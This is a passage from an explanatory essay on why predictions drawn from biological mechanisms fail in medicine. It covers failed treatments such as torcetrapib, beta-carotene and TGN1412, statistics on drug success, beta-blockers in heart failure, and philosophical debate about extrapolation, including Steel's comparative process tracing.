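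The supporting evidence was better than it had been for the antiarrhythmic drugs. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021) traces the interest in CETP to Japanese families with mutations in its gene, who had much more HDL cholesterol than usual and less LDL cholesterol. Mice naturally lack CETP and resist clogged arteries, but became prone to them when researchers added the gene. Rabbits have CETP, and blocking it in several ways, including with torcetrapib, protected their arteries.

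In the ILLUMINATE trial, researchers randomised 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease to torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or to atorvastatin alone. They planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but NEJM Clinician reports that the trial ended after a median of 550 days because too many people on torcetrapib were dying. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1% in patients on torcetrapib and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%. But they also had a 25% higher rate of major cardiovascular events and a 58% higher rate of death than patients on atorvastatin alone.

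Torcetrapib also had effects unrelated to CETP. It raised blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mm Hg and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. It raised blood pressure even in rats, which have no CETP. According to *Obicetrapib*, these side effects came from the structure of the torcetrapib molecule, and later CETP drugs don't share them. But blood pressure alone doesn't seem to account for the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often than those whose blood pressure rose less. The investigators suggested aldosterone, or blocking CETP itself, as other possible causes.

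*High-Density Lipoprotein* doubts that side effects can explain the failure of this whole class of drugs. If HDL cholesterol protected people as expected, raising it by more than 70% should have brought a huge benefit, which only enormous side effects could have cancelled. Another CETP drug, dalcetrapib, raised HDL cholesterol without raising blood pressure, and it didn't save lives either. This is a good argument that HDL cholesterol was the wrong target, but it doesn't explain why patients did worse on torcetrapib than without it. Probably raising HDL cholesterol doesn't prevent heart attacks, and torcetrapib was also harmful in some other way.

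Later evidence supports the first part of that diagnosis. Gene variants that raise only HDL cholesterol show no link with heart disease. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* describes a trial of 30,449 people in which anacetrapib, which blocks CETP and also lowers LDL cholesterol, reduced coronary events. Nurmohamed and colleagues point out that the benefit was about what would be expected from the fall in LDL cholesterol. Their affiliations include NewAmsterdam Pharma, which developed another CETP drug, obicetrapib, specifically to lower LDL cholesterol. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *EC approves Menarini and NewAmsterdam's obicetrapib therapies* reported its European approval in September 2026. CETP therefore remains a drug target, but for lowering LDL cholesterol rather than for raising HDL cholesterol, the original reason for choosing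 it.

### Beta-carotene in smokers

Beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, can neutralise free radicals, reactive molecules in tobacco smoke that damage DNA. The body also turns some of it into vitamin A, which helps the cells lining the lungs develop normally. Many observational studies had found less lung cancer among people who ate more beta-carotene or had more of it in their blood. It was cheap and seemed harmless, so smokers were an obvious group to test it on.

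Finnish and American researchers ran the Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta Carotene Cancer Prevention Study in 29,133 male smokers in Finland aged 50 to 69. They randomised the men to beta-carotene, vitamin E, both or neither, and followed them for five to eight years. They reported in 1994 that 474 men who took beta-carotene had developed lung cancer, compared with 402 who didn't take it, an increase of 18%. Total deaths were also 8% higher among the men who took beta-carotene.

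This result was so unexpected that chance seemed a possible explanation, but a second trial made that unlikely. In the Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET), 18,314 smokers, former smokers and workers exposed to asbestos took either a placebo or a combination of beta-carotene and vitamin A. The investigators stopped the trial 21 months early, in January 1996. Omenn and colleagues reported that year that lung cancer was 28% more common in the group taking the supplements, and death 17% more common. CARET can't show which of the two supplements did the harm, but the Finnish trial tested beta-carotene without vitamin A.

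People had missed that beta-carotene in the blood is a sign of how someone lives. People with high levels eat more fruit and vegetables, and differ in many other ways. In the Finnish trial, men who started with more beta-carotene in their blood went on to get less lung cancer, even though taking it as a pill increased the risk. The mechanism may also work differently in smokers. In 1999 Wang and colleagues gave ferrets high doses of beta-carotene and exposed some of them to smoke. In the smoke-exposed lungs, the beta-carotene broke down into harmful products, and the animals developed changes that can precede cancer. A separate trial of 22,071 American doctors, few of whom smoked, found neither benefit nor harm after about 12 years. Anyone who extrapolated from those doctors to heavy smokers would have wrongly concluded that the pills were safe for them.

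### TGN1412

The fourth case involved only eight people. T cells, the white blood cells that direct the immune system's attacks, normally need two signals to become active. The second comes through CD28, a protein on their surface. The German company TeGenero designed TGN1412, an antibody that could activate T cells through CD28 without the first signal. In rats, a similar antibody mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, and it relieved an arthritis-like disease. TeGenero hoped to use TGN1412 to treat rheumatoid arthritis and a type of leukaemia.

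The safety tests looked reassuring. Human cells in the laboratory didn't react strongly, and macaque monkeys tolerated 50 mg per kilogram. The part of CD28 that the antibody binds seemed to be the same in macaques and humans. For the first human trial, in London in March 2006, researchers chose a dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram, 500 times smaller than the monkeys' dose.

Six healthy men received TGN1412 and two received placebo. Suntharalingam and colleagues, who treated the six men, described their reactions in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (2006). Within 90 minutes all six had begun to react as their immune cells released large amounts of cytokines, proteins that trigger inflammation. Within a day they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All six survived after intensive care.

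Macaque CD28 is similar to human CD28, but tests in macaques missed the danger because the two species carry it on different cells. Eastwood and colleagues showed in 2010 that human effector memory T cells, which respond quickly and release large amounts of cytokines, have CD28 on their surface, while the same cells in macaques have lost it. The laboratory tests were also misleading, because researchers had added the antibody to cells in solution. When Stebbings and colleagues fixed it to a surface in 2007, human cells released large amounts of cytokines. Still, the original idea wasn't entirely wrong. Tabares and colleagues reported in 2014 that volunteers given far smaller doses showed signs of regulatory T cell activity without a cytokine storm.

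### Why famous failures don't give a failure rate

People tell these stories because the treatments failed. Statins also began with a mechanism, since they block an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol, and large trials confirmed that they prevent heart attacks. Success of this kind seldom appears in arguments about mechanistic reasoning. In symbols, doctors want to know

$$P(\text{treatment fails} \mid \text{plausible mechanism})$$

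but a list of notorious failures can at most show that many of them had plausible mechanisms, which is the reverse:

$$P(\text{plausible mechanism} \mid \text{treatment failed})$$

This second number would be high even if mechanisms were an excellent guide, because researchers rarely run large trials of treatments with no plausible mechanism.

The selection can also make mechanisms look more reliable than they are. Without CAST, encainide and flecainide might still count as successes. Nobody can list the harmful treatments that doctors believe in but have never tested. To estimate a failure rate, researchers need a full set of treatments chosen without knowing how each one turned out.

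### How often trials overturn established practices

One way to estimate the failure rate is to look at established practices that researchers later tested. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Prasad and colleagues read every original article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested a practice already in use. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse, a result they call a medical reversal. Another 138 (38%) confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

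Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) later reviewed more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals and found 396 reversals, or about 13%. Their denominator includes trials of new treatments, which can't overturn an established practice. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and the difference between them isn't evidence that medicine had improved.

The surveys show that wide acceptance by doctors is weak evidence that a treatment works, and a plausible mechanism is one common reason for such acceptance. But the 40% figure doesn't mean that doctors are wrong about two practices in five, because researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Nor does it measure how often mechanistic reasoning fails, because doctors had adopted many of these practices on the strength of observational studies,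 small trials or habit. Measuring that would require sorting the practices by the evidence behind them when doctors adopted them.

### How many new drugs succeed

New drugs come closer to what is needed, because nearly all of them enter human trials with some account of how they should work. Companies first check safety and dose in a small phase 1 trial, look for signs of benefit in phase 2, and run large trials in phase 3. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, and its partners followed thousands of drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. Only 28.9% of those that entered phase 2 moved on to phase 3. Of those in phase 3, 57.8% went on to apply for approval, and regulators approved 90.6% of the applications. The chance of getting from phase 2 to approval was therefore

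$$0.289 \times 0.578 \times 0.906 \approx 0.15$$

or about one in seven. From phase 1 it was 7.9%.

These failures are a reason not to skip trials, because experts had picked the drugs, often after years of laboratory and animal work, and companies were risking large sums on them. But a drug can also fail for reasons unrelated to its mechanism, such as the company running out of money, choosing the wrong dose or losing interest. Among phase 2 and 3 failures between 2013 and 2015 for which companies gave a reason, Harrison (2016) found that 52% were due to lack of efficacy and 24% to safety. Approval doesn't prove that the mechanism was correct either, since regulators sometimes accept a surrogate endpoint. And each programme tests a drug in one disease, so the same mechanism can succeed in one programme and fail in another, as when BRAF inhibitors succeeded in melanoma but failed in bowel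 cancer.

There is also no comparison group. If companies tested compounds at random, far fewer than one in seven would probably work. Mechanistic reasoning could therefore be very useful for deciding what to test and still be far too unreliable to replace the test. The figures also cover a long step, from laboratories, animals and small early trials to proven benefit in patients. Mechanistic reasoning would probably do better over the much shorter step from patients in a successful trial to somewhat different patients outside it, which the figures don't measure.

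### Do drugs with genetic support do better?

A comparison between kinds of evidence avoids some of these problems. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, compared drugs with and without human genetic support. A drug has such support if the gene for the protein it targets also affects people's risk of the disease or a closely related trait. They calculated

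$$\text{relative success} = \frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{genetic support})}{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{no genetic support})}$$

for drugs starting in phase 1, and got 2.6. The advantage was larger when researchers could be more confident which gene was responsible.

Better evidence about a drug's mechanism improves its odds of reaching the market, but those odds start low. If 7% of drugs without genetic support reached the market, about 18% of drugs with it would, and more than four in five of those would still fail. Part of the advantage could come from companies persisting longer with targets they trust.

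Genetic support may work well because it resembles trial evidence, rather than because mechanistic reasoning is reliable. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so comparing those who have a variant with those who don't is a little like running a trial. The comparison uses real people and the outcome that matters, and researchers don't need to know how the variant leads to that outcome.

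The newest test of a genetically supported target failed. People who inherit high levels of lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a particle similar to LDL, have more heart disease. In the Lp(a)HORIZON trial, researchers gave the drug pelacarsen or placebo to 8,323 people with high Lp(a) and existing cardiovascular disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78% but made no difference to how soon patients had a heart attack, stroke, urgent artery procedure or cardiovascular death. Novartis and Ionis announced the surprising result in September 2026, and Fidler (2026), in *Novartis, Ionis drug failure spurs questions about an emerging class*, wrote that it could fuel doubts about the whole approach of lowering Lp(a).

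The cardiologist Kausik Ray still thinks Lp(a) causes heart disease. In an interview in Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, he suggests that the drug might work in people with even higher levels, in people whose other risks are uncontrolled, or over a longer period. It might also work before heart disease develops. This is reasonable, because someone who inherits low Lp(a) has it from birth, while these patients started treatment after decades of exposure. But doctors can't act on any of these suggestions until somebody tests them, and for now Ray advises treating patients' other risk factors aggressively.

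## Why do predictions from mechanisms fail, and when can they be trusted?

A prediction from a mechanism can fail even when every fact behind it is true. Encainide did suppress extra heartbeats, and torcetrapib did raise HDL cholesterol, but the people who expected these drugs to save lives had left something out. Howick and colleagues give several general reasons why such predictions keep failing, and think the same reasons make mechanisms an unreliable guide to whether a trial result will hold in new patients. They also describe cases where knowing the mechanism helps, or would have helped if anyone had used it.

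### Unknown pathways

A swallowed drug passes through the gut and liver, which may turn it into other substances, and the blood then carries all of these around the body. Howick uses a metabolism chart from the drug company Roche to show how much of this process is still poorly understood. In some of the chart's 49 explanatory notes, the compilers admit that they don't know which of two reactions comes first, or that a reaction may also occur with another compound. If researchers can't say exactly what the body turns a drug into, they can't list everything the drug will affect. Some unexpected effects are useful, as with sildenafil, which researchers first tested for heart disease and which became Viagra.

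Even a correct mechanism can mislead if another one matters more. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock reasoned that a baby lying on its back might choke to death on its own vomit, so he advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Parents followed this advice until studies showed that babies were safer on their backs. Aronson (2016), in *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*, calls it "a capital mistake" to act on such reasoning before testing it. Spock may have been right about choking, but a baby lying face down on a pillow can also have its airway blocked, as *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* points out.

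A prediction supported by several mechanisms is not much more reliable than one supported by a single mechanism. Researchers thought that hormone replacement therapy, which replaces the oestrogen women lose at menopause, would prevent heart disease by lowering blood fats, widening blood vessels and reducing clots. In observational studies, women who took hormones did have less heart disease. But in 2002 a large randomised trial found more heart disease and strokes among the women taking hormones. Howick notes that in the earlier studies, women who didn't take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones can hardly protect anyone from murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

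### From the laboratory to the patient

Scientists usually discover mechanisms in experiments that exclude most of what might interfere. Howick and colleagues ask why these findings should carry over to ordinary patients any more readily than trial results do. Their example is St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression. It increases the activity of enzymes that help break down many steroids, including male sex hormones. People who take it should therefore have lower levels of these hormones, but a clinical study suggested that they don't, presumably because something in the body compensates.

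The study's results were more mixed than this summary suggests. *Effects of St John's wort (Hypericum perforatum L.) extract on plasma androgen* (2005) reports hormone levels in 12 healthy volunteers before and after they took the herb for 14 days. Most of the hormones, including testosterone, didn't change significantly, but the combined level of two related steroids fell. The herb also speeds up the removal of other steroids, including cortisol and the oestrogen in many contraceptive pills. So the mechanism operates in people, but it doesn't by itself predict the level of a hormone that the body can replace. When a man's testosterone falls, his brain signals his testes to make more, whereas a woman on the pill gets the same dose each day however fast her liver removes it. This would explain the difference, though the study didn't test it.

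### Feedback and beta-blockers

This kind of compensation is common because the body uses feedback to keep many quantities roughly steady. In bowel cancer, for example, feedback through a receptor called EGFR makes drugs that work well in melanoma less effective. Feedback can also make a useful drug look dangerous, as it did with beta-blockers.

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. The body responds by releasing catecholamines, hormones such as adrenaline that bind to beta receptors and make the heart beat faster and harder. Beta-blockers occupy those receptors and weaken the heartbeat, so doctors reasoned that the drugs would remove support that a failing heart depended on. Lorenz and Ravens (2025), in *Finn Waagstein and the paradigm shift in the treatment of heart failure*, recall that a medical student who suggested beta-blockers for heart failure in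 the 1960s would have failed the pharmacology exam.

In the early 1970s Finn Waagstein, a cardiologist in Gothenburg, began to suspect the opposite. He and his supervisor had tied off an artery in rat hearts and measured a massive release of catecholamines, and Waagstein thought this excess might harm the heart. On a night shift he gave a beta-blocker to a dying heart attack patient, whose pain eased within minutes and whose mild heart failure didn't get worse. His seniors accused him of risking patients' lives and moved him to another ward. When he and his colleagues reported improvement in all seven patients they had treated for advanced heart failure, critics called them insane. The researchers then took patients off the drug, saw them get worse, and saw them improve again when treatment resumed.

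Large trials came only in the 1990s. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* gives the results of two of them:

| Trial | Patients | Deaths on beta-blocker | Deaths on placebo | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIBIS-II (bisoprolol) | 2,647 | 11.8% | 17.3% | 1.3 years on average |
| MERIT-HF (metoprolol) | 3,991 | 7.2% | 11.0% | 1 year |

By the MERIT-HF figures, treating 26 patients for a year prevents about one death. *Present and future pharmacotherapeutic agents in heart failure* explains that catecholamines support a failing heart at first, but over time they disturb its rhythm and overload its cells with calcium, which can kill the cells. The old reasoning missed this long-term harm. Its warning was partly right about the short term, and Waagstein always stressed that doctors should raise the dose slowly.

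Waagstein was reasoning from a mechanism too. Two plausible mechanisms had opposite implications, and nobody could work out from physiology alone which would matter more. The newer theory doesn't predict every result either. Another beta-blocker, bucindolol, didn't significantly improve survival, and the benefit of these drugs is doubtful in patients whose hearts still pump a normal share of their blood with each beat.

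The old argument still influences practice. For *Factors Influencing Internal Medicine Resident Beta-Blocker Discontinuation in Acute Decompensated Heart Failure*, Boctor, Brusca and colleagues (2025) asked junior doctors in California about a patient on a beta-blocker who came into hospital with worsening heart failure but no sign of shock. American guidelines recommend continuing the drug, and in a randomised trial patients who continued did no worse than those who stopped. Yet 61% of the 124 doctors would have withheld it on admission, and nearly all of those feared it would send the patient into shock. About half also expected a senior colleague to disagree with continuing, so some may have been following custom more than physiology.

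### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a prediction depends on five links, like the chain from swallowing an antiarrhythmic drug to avoiding sudden death. If researchers are 90% sure of each link, and the links are independent, the probability that all five hold is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Every step sounds convincing, but the whole argument is only a little better than a coin toss.

Howick warns that we can't assume that mechanisms are independent. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere in this range:

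$$1 - (5 \times 0.1) = 0.5 \;\leq\; P(\text{all five hold}) \;\leq\; 0.9$$

The chance that all five links hold is near 90% if they tend to hold or fail together. For example, all five might come from experiments on one species, and whether they hold in humans might depend on how closely that species resembles us. The chance is near 50% if the links rarely fail together, because their separate chances of failure then add up. Feedback can lower the chance toward 50%, because the more strongly a drug acts at one step, the more strongly the body may counteract it at the next.

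Even an exact figure would describe only one pathway. If all five links hold, the drug may still do greater harm through another pathway, as the antiarrhythmic drugs did in CAST. It may also help through another pathway even if one link fails. So 59% is neither the probability that the treatment works nor an upper limit on it.

### Drugs that worsen what they treat

A paradoxical response is one in which a drug has the opposite of its usual effect. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Antidepressants can deepen depression, and antiepileptic drugs can cause seizures. (The two papers that Howick and colleagues cite for the antiepileptics are about pain, but the effect is real. Carbamazepine, for instance, can make some kinds of seizure worse.)

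Howick and colleagues conclude that mechanisms may not behave regularly. If so, showing that two groups of patients share a mechanism doesn't show that it will behave the same way in both. This goes against a long tradition. The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard thought that once doctors knew the parasite behind scabies they could cure the disease "always without any exception", and some modern philosophers make regular behaviour part of the definition of a mechanism. Defenders of regularity can say that a paradoxical response only shows that some further mechanism hasn't been found yet. Howick and colleagues answer that this assumes determinism, which itself needs an argument.

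Researchers have often found the further mechanism. The epilepsy drug valproic acid fatally damages the liver in a few children, and for decades this side effect looked as arbitrary as a paradoxical response. *Evidence of biological mechanisms and health predictions* (Pérez-González and Rocca, 2022) reports that nobody could predict which children were at risk until researchers connected the reaction with mutations affecting a protein called POLG. Drugs that block particular immune signals sometimes cause the kind of inflammatory disease they normally treat. *Pathogenesis of Paradoxical Reactions Associated with Targeted Biologic Agents* (Miyagawa, 2022) reports that these reactions helped researchers work out the pathways behind the diseases. Such successes are a good reason to keep looking, but they don't prove that a further mechanism always exists, because the unexplained cases are the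 ones where nobody has found one.

Benzodiazepines normally calm people but agitate some, and it is hard to predict whom. *Hypersensitivity Reactions to Benzodiazepines Used for Perioperative Premedication* reports that they cause agitation in about 0.86% of sedated endoscopies (examinations with an internal camera), and in 30.7% of patients who have reacted this way before. That is about 36 times the usual rate, so some lasting difference between people must matter. But more than two thirds of those patients don't react again, either by chance or because of something nobody has identified.

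A doctor about to sedate a patient doesn't need to settle this. The risk is about 0.86% on either view, and it is worth asking about earlier reactions even if nobody can explain them. Howick's reply to the defenders of regularity doesn't depend on determinism either. He argues that even if the only problem is our incomplete knowledge, predictions based on that knowledge are still unreliable.

The answer matters more to someone who wants to extrapolate. Suppose half the carriers of some gene variant react badly to a drug, and nobody else does. If 2% of the patients in a trial carry the variant, 1% of all the patients will react. In a population where 10% carry it, 5% will react. If reactions were instead due to chance, and equally likely in everyone, the rate would be 1% in both groups. Researchers usually can't tell which is true, so they shouldn't assume that an unexplained reaction will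 be as common elsewhere as it was in the trial.

### When mechanistic reasoning is good enough

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson don't reject all mechanistic reasoning. In *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010) they argue that poor examples no more discredit good ones than badly run trials discredit good trials. They set two conditions for using it as evidence that a treatment works:

- The chain of inference must be "not incomplete". As Howick later spells out, researchers must have identified the mechanisms linking the treatment to an outcome that patients care about, and established how those mechanisms behave when someone intervenes on them.
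- The reasoning must allow for complexity, including the possibility that a mechanism works only some of the time or sets off others.

The first condition can exclude some arguments even if nobody can be sure that a chain is complete. The doctors who prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs probably thought that theirs was, but the condition excludes their reasoning because nobody had established what suppressing the extra beats does to the death rate. The argument for torcetrapib had the same gap. Few arguments will meet such a strict condition without a good deal of clinical evidence, though the argument for treating goitre with radiotherapy is one that did. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* discusses a less demanding view, on which some mechanistic reasoning provides evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a treatment works.

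Predictions are also safer when a mechanism varies little. Pérez-González and Rocca give the example of inhaled anaesthetics, which interfere with the electrical signalling of nerve cells. Most animals share that signalling, so an anaesthetic will very probably work to some extent in an obese, diabetic patient unlike anyone in the trials. But fat absorbs the gas and releases it slowly, so the duration of the effect is harder to predict.

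Sometimes doctors can check the relevant part of the mechanism in an individual patient. Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and others because an artery bursts. Aspirin makes blood clot less easily, so it helps patients with a blocked artery but may harm those with a burst one. The symptoms can look alike, but doctors can distinguish the two with a CT scan. Howick and colleagues count this as a sound use of mechanisms in extrapolation. Doctors use the mechanism only to decide which group a patient belongs to, and rely on studies of each group for the treatment's effects.

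Benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug, was tested in younger people and then killed elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so the drug stays in their bodies longer. This knowledge was available, but doctors didn't act on it. Howick and colleagues say doctors should have suspected the danger. That is easier to say in hindsight, since many drugs pass through the liver and most don't kill old people. Still, nobody had to predict the deaths to see that the trials were a poor guide to the right dose for an 85-year-old.

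### Warning against an extrapolation and licensing one

Benoxaprofen fits a pattern that several philosophers have noticed. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, argue that evidence of mechanisms is a questionable basis for extending a result to a new population, but can be a trustworthy basis for refusing to. Researchers can justify extending a result only by showing that the two populations are alike in every way that matters, so one important difference is enough to cast doubt on it. Someone who is 90% sure of each link in the five-link chain may be only 59% sure that the whole chain holds, while someone who is 90% sure that a particular link is missing can be at least 90% sure that the chain fails.

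Pérez-González and Rocca apply this to individual patients and add that the pattern reverses for safety:

| Prediction | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment will work | Every relevant part of the mechanism is similar, and nothing interferes | Inhaled anaesthetic (an unusually good case) |
| The treatment won't work | One relevant difference | The patient has antibodies that neutralise botulinum toxin, a muscle relaxant |
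| The treatment is safe | No harmful mechanism, known or unknown | Warfarin, a blood thinner that many foods and drugs can make dangerous |
| The treatment is unsafe | One harmful mechanism | The patient has a gene variant linked to severe allergy to the HIV drug abacavir |

Showing that a treatment is safe is especially hard, because no list of dangers is ever complete. For example, nobody knew until 1989 that grapefruit juice changes the effects of many drugs by blocking an enzyme.

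Doctors can also act on a warning based on fairly weak evidence if being wrong would do little harm. A patient with the abacavir variant might not react to the drug, but the reaction can be fatal and there are other treatments, so doctors choose one of those.

Mechanistic arguments against a treatment vary widely in strength. Not knowing how a treatment could work is weak evidence against it, since people used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Finding that a particular patient lacks a link the mechanism needs is much stronger evidence, though the treatment might still work by another route. The strongest argument is that established science rules out any mechanism, as with retroactive prayer. *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position* discusses the same argument by critics of homeopathy, who point out that many remedies are so dilute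 that probably none of the original substance is left.

Beta-blockers are the main problem for the view that warnings are reliable. Doctors had identified a real mechanism by which the drugs could harm a failing heart, which is all that the last row of the table requires. Pérez-González and Rocca think it unlikely that other mechanisms would completely cancel a harm of this kind, but here the benefits outweighed it. Because doctors heeded the warning, many patients went for about two decades without a drug that would have lengthened their lives. Doctors had good reason to start with low doses and watch patients closely, but the mechanism alone didn't justify ruling the treatment out. The same caution would have been enough for benoxaprofen, in the form of a small trial in elderly patients, at a reduced dose, before doctors prescribed it to them routinely.

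## Can we know that a mechanism is shared without already knowing the answer?

The extrapolator's circle is the worry that a doctor who knew enough about new patients to apply a trial's results to them would no longer need the trial. Philosophers first worked through this problem for animal experiments, where the subjects differ most from the patients and researchers often can't ethically test people.

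### From animal models to the extrapolator's circle

In *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, LaFollette and Shanks (1995) distinguish two uses of animals. Researchers can use animal results to form hypotheses that they then test in people, or they can treat those results as evidence that the same thing would happen in people. LaFollette and Shanks accept the first use but doubt the second, because the second works only if no difference between animals and people affects the outcome. Researchers can be confident of that only after testing people, which the animal tests were meant to avoid.

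An organ can do the same job in two species through different mechanisms. The body gets rid of phenol, a toxic chemical, by attaching either sulphate or glucuronic acid to it. Humans process about 80% of it with sulphate and 12% with glucuronic acid, rats 45% and 40%, while pigs use glucuronic acid for about 95%. LaFollette and Shanks add that close kinship doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism either. Part of their evidence is that humans process phenol more like rats than like pigs, which they call our closer relatives. Geneticists now think rats are closer, so that example fails. Rats and mice are a better example, because they are certainly close relatives but give the same result for only 70% of the substances tested for causing cancer.

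Some defenders of animal tests reply that the tests have a good record, whatever the reason. The philosopher Ronald Giere pointed out that all of the roughly 30 agents then known to cause cancer in humans also cause it in rats at high doses. But a useful test must also come out negative for harmless substances, and in one set of tests rats developed cancer from 19 of 20 substances that probably don't cause it in humans. If both figures are right, then

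$$\frac{P(\text{cancer in rats} \mid \text{causes cancer in humans})}{P(\text{cancer in rats} \mid \text{doesn't cause it in humans})} = \frac{1}{0.95} \approx 1.05$$

If someone thinks a substance is 10% likely to cause cancer in humans, a positive test in rats should raise that estimate to about 10.5%. Twenty substances are too few for a precise figure. Researchers also can't tell from a record like this which of the rats' cancers people should worry about unless they know something about how the substance acts in each species.

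In the 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, Steel turned these doubts into a general problem. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, reviews the book with research on language models in mind and quotes Steel's main statements of the problem. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A result from the study population supports a conclusion about the target only if the two are alike in the ways that affect the outcome.
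2. To show that they are alike, researchers need information about the target.
3. If that information already shows how the treatment affects the outcome in the target, nobody needs the study population.
4. If it shows less than that, someone has to explain why it is enough.

This means that a defence of extrapolation has to explain how partial information about the target can be enough, not that extrapolation is impossible. Steel adds that a good method also has to work despite differences between populations, because two populations nearly always differ in some way that affects the result. LaFollette and Shanks's condition is stricter than many conclusions require. For example, a drug might work twice as well in one species as in another and still work in both.

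### How comparative process tracing works

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the stages of the mechanism in the study population. They then use what they know about related species to judge where the target is likely to differ, and compare the two populations only at those stages. They can often save work by comparing them at a stage close to the outcome.

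Suppose a cause $C$ leads to an outcome $Y$ through three stages:

$$C \to A \to B \to E \to Y$$

Researchers may suspect that $A$ or $B$ works differently in the target but be able to measure only $E$. If $C$ changes $E$ in the target much as it does in the study population, then either $A$ and $B$ work alike in both populations, or their differences don't affect what reaches $E$. Researchers don't need to know which. If $C$ leaves $E$ unchanged in the target, something upstream has blocked the effect. So an upstream difference matters only if it changes how $C$ affects $E$, provided that $E$ is a bottleneck, meaning that the whole effect of $C$ on $Y$ must pass through it.

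The comparison at $E$ does not check whether the last step, from $E$ to $Y$, differs between the populations, or whether the treatment reaches $Y$ by a route that avoids $E$. The antiarrhythmic drugs, for example, suppressed extra heartbeats but killed patients by another route.

### Aflatoxin in mice, rats and humans

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that moulds produce on stored food. It causes liver cancer in rats, but mice resist it. People exposed to more of it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a viral infection that also causes liver cancer. Nobody could ethically run a trial, so researchers wanted to know whether humans are more like rats or mice.

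The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. In phase I, enzymes turn it into a reactive substance, and in phase II, other enzymes neutralise that substance. Any of it that isn't neutralised can bind to DNA and form lumps called adducts, which lead to mutations. Researchers found the characteristic mutation in cancer-promoting genes of exposed rats but not of unexposed ones. The table combines the passages that Trott quotes with Trott's commentary.

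| Stage | Mice | Rats | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I: makes the reactive substance | Yes, fastest | Yes | Yes |
| Phase II: neutralises it | Very effectively | Poorly | Poorly |
| DNA adducts | Fewest | More | Most, in laboratory cells |
| Characteristic mutation | – | Yes, in living animals | Yes, in laboratory cells |
| Liver cancer from aflatoxin | Resistant | Yes | The question |

Mice make the reactive substance fastest in phase I, but phase II more than offsets this, so comparing phase I alone would wrongly rank mice as the species in most danger. Adduct counts reflect the net result of both phases, which makes them a better basis for comparing the species.

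Steel concludes that rats are a better model for humans than mice are. Since human cells had even more adducts than rat cells did, humans might be in at least as much danger as rats. But Trott notes that this compares human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, and the dish itself could account for the difference.

The method also aims only to show whether a cause promotes an outcome. In *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, Russo (2009) explains the theorem behind it. Suppose a cause promotes an outcome in the study population, and none of its pathways there works against the others. If the mechanism is intact in at least some members of the target population, the cause promotes the outcome there too. This can show that aflatoxin causes some human cancers, but not how many. That may be enough to act on for a poison, but a doctor prescribing a drug also needs to know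 whether its benefit is large enough to outweigh the harm.

Russo also doubts that the method suits randomised trials, since researchers may come out of a trial with no mechanism to compare with anything.

### Did the human evidence make the rats redundant?

Howick and colleagues argue that Steel's aflatoxin example is still circular. To show that phase I is similar in rodents and people, Steel cites a study that included people, which they say makes the rodent study redundant. They say the same about phase II. They don't think bottlenecks help either, because anyone who knows where the bottlenecks are in people can ignore what happens upstream in rats, but still has to study people to find out whether the downstream stages are similar.

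They also complain that the human evidence on phase II came only from laboratory tests on blood samples, not clinical outcomes. This is a fair criticism, but it undermines the claim that the animal experiments were redundant, because tests that didn't measure cancer can't replace experiments in which animals got cancer. A researcher with only the human results would know that people neutralise the reactive substance poorly and that it damages their DNA. The rat experiments show that exposure leads to tumours, and the contrast with mice suggests that effective neutralisation prevents them.

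The objection is stronger when the human data cover the whole chain. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the simplest case, in which $X$ affects $Y$ through $Z$. If researchers show in the target population that $X$ changes $Z$ and that $Z$ changes $Y$, they can conclude that $X$ affects $Y$ there without looking at the study population.

Even then, they may not know how large the effect is or whether another pathway cancels it. If knowledge of mechanisms is as unreliable as Howick and colleagues say, it will rarely make a controlled study unnecessary.

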